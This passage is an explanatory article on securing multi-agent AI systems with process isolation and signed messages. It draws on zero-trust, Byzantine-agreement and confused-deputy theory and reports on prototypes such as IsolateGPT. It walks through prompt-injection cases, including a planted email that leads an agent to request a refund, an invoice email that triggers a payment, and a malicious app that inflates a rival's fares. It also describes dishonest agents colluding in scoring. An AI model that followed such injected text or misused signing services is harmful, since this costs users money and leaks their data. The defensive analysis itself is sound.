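# Isolating AI system components with signed messages: what the design protects and what it leaves exposed

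## How isolated modules and signed messages work

An AI system that carries out tasks often consists of several programs. For example, a planner divides up a job, a document reader fetches what the planner needs, a tool runner executes commands and a payment agent moves money. To limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, engineers can run these programs separately and let them exchange only messages whose sender the receiver can verify cryptographically. The cryptography is standard, but language models drive many of the senders, and a few lines of text can change what a language model does.

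*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) introduces a protocol for messages between agents with the example of a customer who wants a refund on order 81. Agent A, which handles customer service, tells agent B, which makes payments, that a person named Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on the order, and asks B to pay out $120. B has no evidence beyond the message itself. Another program may have sent it in A's name or changed the amount on the way. A may also have mistaken a failed lookup for an approval, or a stranger may have manipulated A with a planted email. Signatures work well against impersonation and changed amounts, but they do much less when A itself is wrong.

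### Modules, isolation and agents

A module is a separately running part of an AI system, such as a model-driven agent like A, a document retriever or a tool runner. Isolation means running modules so that none can read or change another's memory, files or keys except through permitted channels. Operators isolate modules by running them in separate processes, under separate user accounts or on separate machines. Signatures depend on isolation because a key identifies its owner only while nobody else can use it. If A shares a process with the document reader, a flaw in the reader can expose A's key, and whoever exploits the flaw can then sign refund requests as A.

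*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses "agent" for any AI model with tool access. The term has the same meaning here, and the model is a language model. The model writes a tool call, such as an instruction to pay $120, and the surrounding software, called the runtime, executes it.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a model's input and that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A reads the customer's email to do its job. If the customer writes that Alice has already approved the refund and that A should notify payments, the model may act on this because the operator's instructions and the customer's words reach it in the same form. Ghosh gives two more reasons to doubt what agents report. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so A's reports are unreliable even when nobody has attacked it. In a chain of agents, a false statement that one agent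 accepts also becomes a premise for every agent after it.

### Zero trust

The rule for how modules should treat one another, called zero trust, comes from corporate networks. Organisations used to defend the edge of the network and give broad access to anyone inside, so an intruder who got in could move freely from machine to machine. Under zero trust, a system authenticates every request (establishes who sent it) and authorises it (decides whether that sender may have what it asks for), even if the request comes from inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard account from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request and granting only the access needed (least privilege), on the assumption that an attacker is already in the network.

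Rose and colleagues use the example of an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move around a departure area in which everyone counts as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and advise making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting. In the refund case, the checkpoint belongs directly in front of B's payment function. Being on the same company network does not authorize A to spend money, and neither does its permission to look up orders.

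The 2020 document specifies that access is granted per session, and it allows for a system that may have authenticated the requester only "sometime recently". Designs that sign every message are stricter, which makes sense for agents because A can be sound when it authenticates and then be compromised by a hostile email it reads five minutes later.

Checking each connection separately still leaves a gap. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes it for three parties. Suppose A authenticates B, and B authenticates a bank connector. A then depends on the connector without having verified anything about it. Red Hat proposes carrying identity and permission explicitly along the whole path.

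### What A2A and MCP carry

Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. One, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines messages, tasks, artifacts and agent cards. A message is made of parts, which can be text, file references or structured data. Both sides track a task by its identifier, and artifacts are what the task produces. An agent card is a small file in which an agent publishes its identity, skills and address. A2A suits isolated modules because it is designed to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools.

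The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an application built on a language model to outside data and tools. Its servers offer resources (data), prompts (message templates) and tools (functions the model can call). A's request to B would travel over A2A, and B's call to a payment service over MCP. Neither protocol determines whether B should trust what A tells it. According to its specification, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level and leaves them to implementors. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) notes that A2A messages carry no integrity fields.

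### One signed refund request

A signed message is a message with a cryptographic tag that shows which key produced it and that it has not changed since. Reduced to essentials, the refund request in Ghosh's protocol looks like this:

| Field | Value in the refund request | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent A | Identity that the signature vouches for |
| Receiver | Agent B | Stops anyone else acting on it |
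| Time | Moment of signing | Lets B refuse old messages |
| One-time number (nonce) | Fresh random value | Lets B recognise a repeat |
| Content | Refund request, amount 12000 cents, order 81 | What A wants |
| Signature | Name of the key, and the tag itself | Covers every field above |

Before anyone can sign this, both sides have to agree on its exact bytes. A program may write the amount before the order number or after it, with or without spaces, and the meaning stays the same while the bytes differ. A signature over the raw bytes would then fail on honest traffic. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which deals with relays between an agent and its model provider, lists the harmless changes a relay can make: reordering fields, normalising whitespace, reassembling a streamed reply. The cure is a canonical form. Ghosh uses a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS),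 which sorts the field names, strips optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers, so that one message has only one spelling. The signing step is then:

- bytes = JCS(message without its signature field, plus the label "pcm.message.v0")
- signature = Sign(private key, bytes)

The label prevents a signature made for one purpose from being used for another. The same key signs both messages and permissions, with a different label for each. Without the labels, an attacker might present a signed permission as a signed message.

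Designers can choose how much of a message to sign. Ghosh signs every field except the signature itself. *Rewriting the Response Path* signs a record of four items (the session, the turn, a hash of the request and a hash of the action the model ordered) and leaves out prose and usage data. A hash is a short value computed from some data, and it changes if the data change. Signing more fields causes more false alarms when a relay makes a harmless change, but signing too few lets an attacker edit a field that affects what happens.

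In Ghosh's protocol A never touches the key. It composes the request and passes it to an attesting signer, a service outside the agent's control that holds the keys, records events and signs on the agent's behalf. The signer refuses if the sender field names anyone but the caller, and it fills in the time and the nonce itself. B, on receiving the message, works through these checks:

1. B parses the message strictly and rejects anything malformed, including unknown fields.
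2. B looks up the named key among those it already trusts and verifies the signature over the canonical bytes.
3. B compares the content with its definition of a refund request. The amount must be a whole number, and the text "12000" in quotation marks fails.
4. B confirms that the receiver field names B.
5. B confirms that the time lies within a window, 300 seconds by default, and that it has not seen the nonce from this sender before.
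6. B checks A's authority, meaning a signed permission that covers this request.

If any of these checks fails or cannot be completed, B does not pay. Refusing to act in such cases is called failing closed.

If an outsider forges a request in A's name, the request fails the signature check because the outsider has no key that B trusts. Another agent that uses the same signer cannot forge A's requests either, because the signer will not put A's name on that agent's messages. Signatures are most effective against transit tampering, which is changing a message after its sender has produced it and before its receiver reads it. If a relay changes 12000 to 92000, the bytes change and the signature no longer matches, so the request fails the same check.

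A replayed request is harder to catch because the message is genuine. An attacker records A's message and sends it again, hoping for a second $120, and the signature verifies. B rejects the copy because the nonce is repeated if it arrives within five minutes, and because it falls outside the time window after that. B needs both checks. With only the window, copies would succeed for five minutes, and with only the nonces, B would have to remember every message it had ever accepted. If B restarts with an empty list of nonces, Ghosh's rules make it refuse anything signed before the restart, and A sends a new request. If B runs as several instances, they must share one list, or an attacker could present the same message once to each.

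In a misdirected request, someone forwards A's genuine message to a second payment agent so that both pay. The signature is valid, the message is recent, and the second agent has never seen the nonce, so only the receiver field shows that the message was misdirected. Ghosh checks the receiver field before the nonce so that a message meant for another agent does not take up an entry in the wrong agent's nonce list.

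### Shared-key tags, digital signatures and mutual TLS

Three mechanisms can authenticate the refund request, and they differ in who can check the result and in how far the protection reaches.

| Mechanism | Who can verify | Where protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-key tag | Only holders of the secret key, each of whom could also have made the tag | At the circle of key holders: the tag proves nothing to an outsider |
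| Digital signature | Anyone with the sender's public key | At the moment of signing: whatever the signer received, it signed |
| Mutual TLS | The two ends of one connection, while it lasts | Where the connection ends, even if that is a relay |

A shared-key tag is a hash computed from a secret key and the message, usually with HMAC. In Kodathala's system, each user shares a secret key with a gateway, a checkpoint on a separate machine. The user's software computes the tag over five items in canonical form: the user, the session, a hash of the message text, a nonce and the time. The gateway checks the time window, then the tag, then the nonce. Checking the nonce last is sensible because if the gateway recorded nonces before checking tags, an attacker could intercept a message and send on a damaged copy, and the gateway would then refuse the real one.

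Shared keys are fast and simple, but if modules A and B share one, B can forge a valid request from A, and an auditor investigating a disputed refund cannot tell which of them wrote it. The number of keys also grows quickly, and ten modules that all talk to one another need 45 if each pair has its own.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The sender signs with the private key, and receivers verify with the public key, which cannot be used to sign. B can therefore check the refund request without being able to forge one, and an auditor can check it again months later from a stored copy. The signature stays with the message through relays, queues and databases. This protection depends on the quality of the verifying code. Ghosh notes that many libraries skip a test for certain degenerate public keys, and a receiver that had such a key on its trusted list would accept a forged signature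 on any message.

TLS is the encryption behind secure web pages. Ordinarily only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends do. TLS hides the refund request from eavesdroppers, which a signature does not. But it protects data only while it travels over a connection. If A's traffic passes through a relay that decrypts it and opens a second connection to B, the relay can change the refund amount even if both connections are secure. TLS also leaves B with no proof of what A sent to show an auditor. It is therefore sensible to use signatures and TLS together, which is why Ghosh leaves confidentiality to TLS. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* likewise recommends authentication, signed exchange and mutual TLS between a model, its retriever and its tools, though the guide relies largely on software vendors' pages.

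### Why ordinary code must verify the messages and hold the keys

The language model inside B receives a signature as text in its input, and anyone can type text that looks like a signature, followed by "signature verified". Telling a valid signature from an invalid one requires exact arithmetic on numbers up to 77 digits long. A conventional program can check one of Ghosh's messages in about a millisecond, but a model predicting text cannot do so reliably. B's model could call a program to do the arithmetic, but the program would then be the verifier, and a hostile line in the input might still cause the model to disregard the result. The runtime therefore has to verify the message first and withhold the payment if verification fails, regardless of the model's output.

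Kodathala builds on the same observation, that agents act on text they cannot verify. His gateway bases authority only on the verified identity attached to the session, so a message gains no authority by claiming that an owner approved the action. *Signed but Not Safe* also assigns the check to each receiver's runtime. In that study, more violations got through under attack when the deciding check was a language model instead of code.

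Keys also need to be isolated. If A's key sat in its prompt or in a file it could read, one injected instruction might be enough to make A reveal it, and the thief could then sign refunds from anywhere until someone noticed. If a separate signer holds the key, an attacker who controls A can request signatures only as A, and only while the signer keeps accepting A's requests. Permission rules should be kept outside the agent's process too. Kodathala argues that when a process is compromised, so is any permission system inside it, so he keeps keys and rules on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. He adds that an outside checkpoint governs only the calls that pass through it, so the operator has to disable any overlapping tools that the runtime still holds.

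This design moves trust from the models to a smaller set of components. The signer, the verifying code and B's list of trusted keys form the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claims to hold. If the signer doesn't work correctly, the whole design fails. The argument for trusting the signer and verifying code is that they are short, conventional programs that people can test.

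### Origin, integrity, permission and truth

The checks on the refund request cover three things: who sent the message, whether anyone changed it, and whether the sender is allowed to make the request. A valid signature establishes only the first two. Similarly, Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature on an agent card shows that the card is intact, but the reader must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

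In Ghosh's protocol, the permission is a grant, which the signer issues only after Alice has approved its exact terms. This grant lets A request refunds of up to $200 each on order 81 for one hour, and A may not pass the right on. A request for $250 would fail even with a valid signature. Red Hat gets a similar effect with access tokens. Each token is limited to one audience, a narrow set of actions and a short life, and names both the user and the agent acting for that user. Such limits apply to each request separately, so within the hour A could have a second $120 request signed with a fresh nonce, and it would also satisfy the grant. To prevent this, B needs to record that order 81 has already been refunded.

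A valid signature doesn't establish whether the content is true or whether paying is wise. As Ghosh puts it, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." An honest agent with bad information can also sign false content. Pre-signing corruption means causing a module to produce wrong content that then gets a valid signature. In the planted email example, A states in good faith that the parcel never arrived, the signer signs the statement as A's, and every check on origin and integrity passes. A is then an untrusted module, meaning one that holds valid credentials but may be mistaken, hijacked or dishonest.

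Some designs narrow the gap by requiring evidence from a party other than the sender. Ghosh attaches records from a log that A cannot write to, and B treats any claim that rests only on A's report as unproven. These records can show that Alice approved the refund, but not whether she was right to. If she relied only on A's account of the missing parcel and that account was false, the refund is a mistake even though she did approve it.

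## What theory guarantees about signed messages and isolation

A security proof holds against an attacker with specified powers, so whether a proof covers the refund request that agent A sends to agent B depends on who the attacker is. The theory of signatures offers very strong guarantees against a stranger on the network but much weaker ones against A itself, and some of the relevant results are about what no design can achieve.

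### An attacker who controls the network

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, described the attacker that protocol designers still assume by default. Their "saboteur" can obtain any message that crosses the network. The saboteur is also a legitimate user who can start a conversation with anyone and be contacted by anyone. In the form that became standard, as *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* explains, every message between honest parties passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it. But the attacker cannot break the cryptography. It can decrypt a message only with the right key, and can build new messages only from keys and messages it already has.

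The model also assumes that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of everyone's public keys, and that only A knows A's private key. In the refund case, the attacker controls everything between A and B but nothing inside either of them.

Even with perfect cryptography, a protocol can fail against this attacker. Dolev and Yao studied secrecy, and their opening example has A send B a secret M, which B confirms by sending M back. Write E_B(M) for M encrypted so that only B can read it. The names of sender and receiver travel outside the encrypted part. A saboteur Z then proceeds as follows:

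1. A sends B the message (A, E_B(M), B), and Z intercepts it.
2. Z sends B the message (Z, E_B(M), B), which differs only in the sender's name.
3. B follows the protocol and answers (B, E_Z(M), Z).
4. Z decrypts the answer and reads M.

Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part repairs the protocol. When Dolev and Yao added another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol, it became breakable again, so more cryptography does not always mean more security. The example helps explain why Ghosh's signature covers the sender and receiver fields as well as the refund.

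Z has a valid key in this example, so the model has always included dishonest participants. But its guarantees cover only conversations between two honest participants. If A is dishonest, a theorem that A and B can talk safely in the presence of Z no longer applies.

Researchers who want a stronger attacker have to add its powers explicitly. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), which verifies models of the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp, starts with its verification tool's built-in network attacker and adds rules that leak users' keys. *AgentRFC* (2026) adds powers that matter for AI agents: planting instructions in tool outputs, forging tools' and agents' descriptions of what they can do, and passing on delegated rights beyond their original scope.

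*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol suite for agents, goes further and assumes that the attacker controls an agent's application logic but cannot extract the agent's key or compromise the kernel, the component that signs with it. The security analysis also assumes that the kernel never signs anything without authorisation. This is hard to ensure when a hijacked language model writes the requests, because the kernel must recognise an unauthorised payment that looks like an ordinary one.

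### What unforgeability promises

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, gave the definition of a secure signature that fits this setting. It works like a game. The attacker knows A's public key and may ask A to sign messages:

- The attacker obtains signatures on messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
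- The attacker then outputs a message m* and a signature s*.
- The attacker wins if s* is a valid signature on m* and m* is not among m₁, …, m_q.

A scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time wins with more than a negligible probability. (Formally, the time may grow only as a polynomial in the key-length parameter, and a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.) The attacker wins even if m* is gibberish, which makes the guarantee stronger. A relay that has watched a million refund requests, and chosen many of them, cannot produce a valid one for 92000 cents unless A has signed that exact message. Like most guarantees in cryptography, this one rests on an unproven assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues based theirs on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

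Because m* must be new, the definition of forgery excludes replaying a genuine request, which A did sign, and getting A to sign something harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues say directly that the second isn't forgery, and compare it to passing around an authentic handwritten signature. They also mention a notary who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. A signing service that signs whatever A submits is in much the same position. In the planted-email case, the attacker uses only the first step of the game, which the rules allow, so the theorem still holds even though the money is gone.

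Experiments support this. When *Signed but Not Safe* tested an attack of this kind, every violation with a signed manifest (the record that one agent hands to another) came from a manifest that the attack had corrupted before signing. Protecting the key therefore leaves open whether an agent under prompt injection can still get an unauthorised payload signed while its key stays safe in hardware, which *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) poses as a separate question.

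### One commander, two lieutenants and a traitor

Signatures do offer some protection against dishonest insiders. The classic result comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who wanted computers to keep working when some components send conflicting information to different parts of the system. In their story, a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to lieutenants who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

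- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

A commander and two lieutenants exchange unsigned messages, and one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "He said retreat." Lieutenant 1 still has to attack, because a loyal commander gave that order.

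Now suppose that the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal, reports, "He said retreat." Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before and can't tell the two situations apart, so Lieutenant 1 attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. The two loyal lieutenants now do different things, which breaks the first condition. No procedure for the lieutenants can prevent this, because the messages don't contain the information they need.

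Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger armies, showing that no solution exists for m traitors with fewer than 3m + 1 generals. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each simulate m of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A solution does exist with 3m + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven. With four generals, where the third lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant takes the majority of the commander's order and the other two lieutenants' reports, which gives the right answer.

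Signatures remove this bound. The commander signs each order, and each lieutenant forwards the signed order to the other. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 can no longer claim that the commander said retreat, because he would need a retreat order with the commander's signature. Lieutenant 1 has only one signed order and obeys it. If the commander is the traitor and signs conflicting orders, both lieutenants receive both orders and know that he is the traitor. They then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever orders conflict, and do the same thing.

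With signatures, a solution exists for any number of traitors, though the problem is trivial with fewer than two loyal generals. Even with signatures, coping with m traitors may require waiting for messages relayed by m other lieutenants.

Suppose A tells B to refund $120 but tells the bookkeeping module that the refund is $20. Both messages carry valid signatures, and B's checks find nothing wrong. If B and the bookkeeping module forward A's messages to each other, they can detect the contradiction, and the signatures show that A sent both. The protection therefore depends on receivers exchanging the messages they get, which an ordinary signature check does not include.

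The guarantee also depends on messages getting through. Lamport and colleagues first assume reliable delivery, then show that the signed version still works with broken lines as long as a chain of working connections joins the loyal generals. In the standard network model, the attacker can cut every connection. B can then refuse to act, which prevents a wrong payment but also blocks the right one.

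### A false order sent to everyone

Suppose instead that the traitorous commander signs "attack" for both lieutenants, knowing that the enemy is waiting. The lieutenants compare orders, find no conflict and attack. All loyal lieutenants have obeyed the same order, so the first condition holds. The second condition doesn't apply, because the commander isn't loyal. The algorithm has therefore worked as specified, even though the army is defeated. In the same way, if A tells every module that the parcel never arrived when it did, they will all receive the same false message with a valid signature.

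Lamport and colleagues wanted to keep a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they declined to define a bad plan because that is hard to formalise. In real computers, they note, a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their algorithms only ensure that every processor uses the same values. For important inputs, they advise using several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The equivalent for a refund would be a second module that checks with the courier. Another copy of the same model reading the same planted email would be a much weaker check, since whatever fooled one copy will probably fool the other.

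The theorems hold whatever the traitors do, but only if the loyal generals carry out the algorithm exactly, which language models may not do. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of prompted language models can fail to agree even when fewer than a third of them misbehave. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed a number, exchanged messages and tried to settle on a common value in which none of them had a stake. With a single misbehaving agent, the success rate collapsed. Larger groups agreed less reliably even when no agent misbehaved. These results are consistent with the theorems, and they suggest that conventional code should run the agreement procedure while the models supply the values.

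*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of such agents. It argues that model outputs vary from run to run, and that the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads, whereas the theory assumes a fixed number. The point about variation is right for systems that run the same task several times and take a majority vote, because five working copies of a model may write five different answers. It matters less for the signed-order algorithm, which only has to deliver one sender's value consistently, however the sender produced it. The point about spreading seems more serious. If an operator plans for one traitor among six modules and all six read the same hostile document, more than one may be compromised.

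Designs that use signatures against misbehaving agents still leave some misbehavior possible. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), some agents write answers, others score them, and all of them sign their messages. The threat model still includes dishonest agents that insert advertisements into answers, or give full marks to their accomplices and zero to honest agents.

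### The confused deputy

In the refund case, A is still trying to do its job when the planted email misleads it, and it uses permissions it really has, so it isn't a traitor in any ordinary sense. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same kind of failure in a program without a language model.

The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run. The operating system let this one write files in its own directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

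A signature on the compiler's request would have changed nothing, because the request was authentic and the compiler was allowed to make it. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the operating system, without being able to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

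*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents in terms of R, the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The condition is met when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, answers. Checking the user's permissions instead of the agent's would prevent this, but not the planted-email attack, in which the person giving instructions isn't the authenticated user.

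*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through such a case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

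Hardy's solution carries over only in part. The compiler's programmers knew which file was for statistics and which was for debugging, so they could attach the right capability to each. A language model chooses which authority to use by reading text that mixes the operator's words with the stranger's. Designers can give the model fewer capabilities to misuse, as Ghosh does with a grant for a single order, or they can track which data influenced a request. Tracking has theoretical support. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data not influence trusted results. Narrower authority also helps when an agent is fully compromised. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) identifies over-broad permissions as the reason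 the damage from a compromised sub-agent extends beyond its task.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) posed the classic isolation problem of how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure it won't pass the data to anyone else. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a program's failure to do its job well, which shows up in wrong outputs.

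Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical because almost any useful program calls on other programs or on the system that runs it. The customer therefore has to trust that system to block every route by which information might escape, including routes that nobody designed for communication. Lampson thought such a system was possible, but he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every route in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested limiting how much information can get through a route when blocking it completely would take too many resources. Isolation thus narrows the unintended channels between modules but seldom removes them all.

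Intended channels can leak as well. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a monitor checks permissions but ignores the content and quantity of what passes, it can't prevent leakage to a destination that is both authorised and visible from outside. For example, if A may write to customers, neither a permission check nor a signature will stop A from including someone else's address in a message.

### How far one compromised module reaches

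A simple calculation for a hypothetical system shows how much signatures narrow the problem. Suppose the system has six modules, each of which may send messages to the other five, and an attacker controls one module. The system has 6 × 5 = 30 directed links, counting A to B and B to A separately.

| Arrangement | Links on which the module can send | With n modules |
|---|---|---|
| No sender checks | 30 | n(n − 1) |
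| Signatures | 5 | n − 1 |
| Signatures and a central hub | 1 | 1 |

With no sender checks, the compromised module can put any name on any message, so it can imitate traffic on all 30 links, although a false name deceives nobody on the five that lead back to the module itself. With signatures, it can send only under its own name, to its five neighbours. Under the threat model of *CONTINUITY* (2026), an attacker can likewise sign invalid messages with a compromised component's key but cannot forge messages under an uncompromised key.

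With a hub, every module sends its messages to one central component, which checks them and passes them on. The compromised module now has only one link, and the hub can refuse any message the module isn't authorized to send. But if the modules trust whatever the hub delivers, an attacker who takes it over can again forge messages on all 30 links. The modules can prevent this forgery by also verifying the original sender's signature, though the hub can still withhold or delay messages.

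These figures cover only the first step. A signed message can contain text that hijacks the model that reads it, and the hijacked receiver will then sign the attacker's messages with its own key. If all five neighbours are hijacked, the attacker can again use 5 + 5 × 5 = 30 links, with a valid signature on every message. Some links also matter more than others, and an attacker needs only one if it leads to the payment agent.

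### What remains open to each attacker

How much a hijacked module can do depends on its signer. Both strict and permissive signers keep the key away from the module, but a strict signer also refuses requests that break a policy, while a permissive one signs whatever the module submits in the module's own name. The table treats these as separate attackers because a stolen key and a misused signing service require different defences.

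Everything else depends on the signer and on the registry that tells receivers which public key belongs to whom. Ghosh assumes that the attacker can control the sending agent completely but cannot reach the signer. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), which describes a prototype that signs records with a shared key, acknowledges that all its guarantees about which records to admit fail if an attacker obtains that key. A false registry entry does similar damage without key theft, because if the registry lists the attacker's key under A's name, B will accept the attacker's signatures as A's. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual work without experiments, adds two conditions beyond intact keys: every path to an action must pass through a correct checkpoint, and the system must execute exactly the action it verified.

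| Attacker | What isolation does | What signing does | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Protects data inside modules, but not messages on the network | Nothing, since signed messages remain readable | Message contents, unless encryption hides them |
| Impersonator | Keeps the modules' keys out of reach | Lets receivers reject messages in a false name | Blocked traffic and mistakes in the verifying code |
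| Altering relay | Little, because the message has already left its module | Exposes any change to a signed field | Unsigned fields, reading, delay and deletion |
| Hijacked module without key access (strict signer) | Protects the key and limits access to other modules | Restricts the module to its own name and to requests within policy | False content that the policy allows, and unintended channels |
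| Module free to request signatures (permissive signer) | Protects the key from theft, but not from misuse | Restricts the module to its own name and records which module sent what | Any harmful message that receivers will act on, with a valid signature |
| Compromised signer or registry | Makes the break-in harder, but does little afterwards | Nothing for the affected keys, since false messages pass the check | Impersonation of every module whose key is affected, within whatever limits other components enforce |

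## Prototype systems and the attacks they were tested against

Proofs about signatures and isolation describe ideal systems, but since 2024 researchers have built real ones around language models and attacked them. Each relies on different trusted parts, such as a central program that relays messages, a registry of agents, a chip that holds cryptographic keys, a separate computer that checks rules, or the operating system's kernel. A hijacked module can still do whatever those parts allow, and the tests give some idea of how much that is.

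### IsolateGPT

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design for assistants that run apps from outside developers. Each app consists of the addresses of functions the model can call and a plain-language description of what the app does. An ordinary assistant loads all the descriptions into one model's input, so a malicious app's description can include instructions that change how the model treats the other apps.

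IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process, with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and plans which apps to use. The hub and each app also have an operator, a conventional program without a language model, and only operators can pass messages between processes. Suppose the email app needs a file from the cloud drive app:

1. The email app's model works out that it needs a file and tells its operator.
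2. The operator asks the hub for that function, without knowing which app provides it.
3. The hub chooses an app and returns the required formats for the request and the reply, along with temporary identifiers.
4. The email app's operator sends a request in the required format, and the hub forwards it if the user consents.
5. The drive app's operator checks the format, and its model carries out the request. The reply returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.

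Operators drop malformed requests. They can check a date or a whole number automatically, because such a field leaves little room for a hidden instruction. They can't do this with free text, since a malicious instruction may also be valid text. IsolateGPT therefore prompts the user to decide whether to allow the request. Its hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user if the request wasn't in the plan. Later systems such as CaMeL and FIDES instead restrict what a hijacked module can do.

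IsolateGPT's hub controls every channel, so the design relies on it rather than on signatures to establish who sent a message. Wu and colleagues trust the hub, the operating system and the models, although they accept that hostile text can mislead a model. They exclude attacks that stay inside a single app. If a hostile email hijacks the email app, IsolateGPT tries only to stop the attack from reaching other apps.

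For comparison, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, which has the same features as IsolateGPT but no isolation, and ran both systems on GPT-4. They used 1,598 attacks, 1,054 from an existing benchmark and 544 of their own. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, and many of the others failed because GPT-4 detected the malicious instruction. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks, or about 120, led to a permission dialog, and every dialog included a warning.

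The 20.2% are completed attacks, while the 7.6% are attacks that still need a user's approval. The share of those that succeed could range from zero, if users always refuse, to as much as the full 7.6%, if they always agree. The experiment counted approval dialogs but did not test how people respond to them.

Wu and colleagues also staged some cases in detail. In one, a ride-hailing app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. VanillaGPT did so, but in IsolateGPT the instruction never reached the competitor's process. Another case involved no attacker. A travel app asked for "personal information", and VanillaGPT gave it details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had shared earlier to book a doctor's appointment. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. Signatures would not have helped in either case, because nobody forged or altered a message.

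Isolation did not reduce accuracy. Both systems gave the right final answer to 95% of the requests that needed apps to work together, and to all the other requests that used apps. But it did take more time:

| Type of request | Number tested | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
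| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the slowdown was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. This figure depends heavily on the mix of requests, since 62 of the 103 used one app or none. For requests that used 10 to 13 apps, the average time rose from 58 to 127 seconds. Most of the extra time went on planning and retrieving memories, which each app's model does separately. The software granted all permissions automatically during these measurements, so the times leave out the time a user would spend reading dialogs. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a 10% sample of the requests.

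### SAGA

IsolateGPT serves one user through one hub. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents that belong to different people and run on different devices. A central service called the Provider registers agents and controls which agents may contact which others, but it does not relay their conversations.

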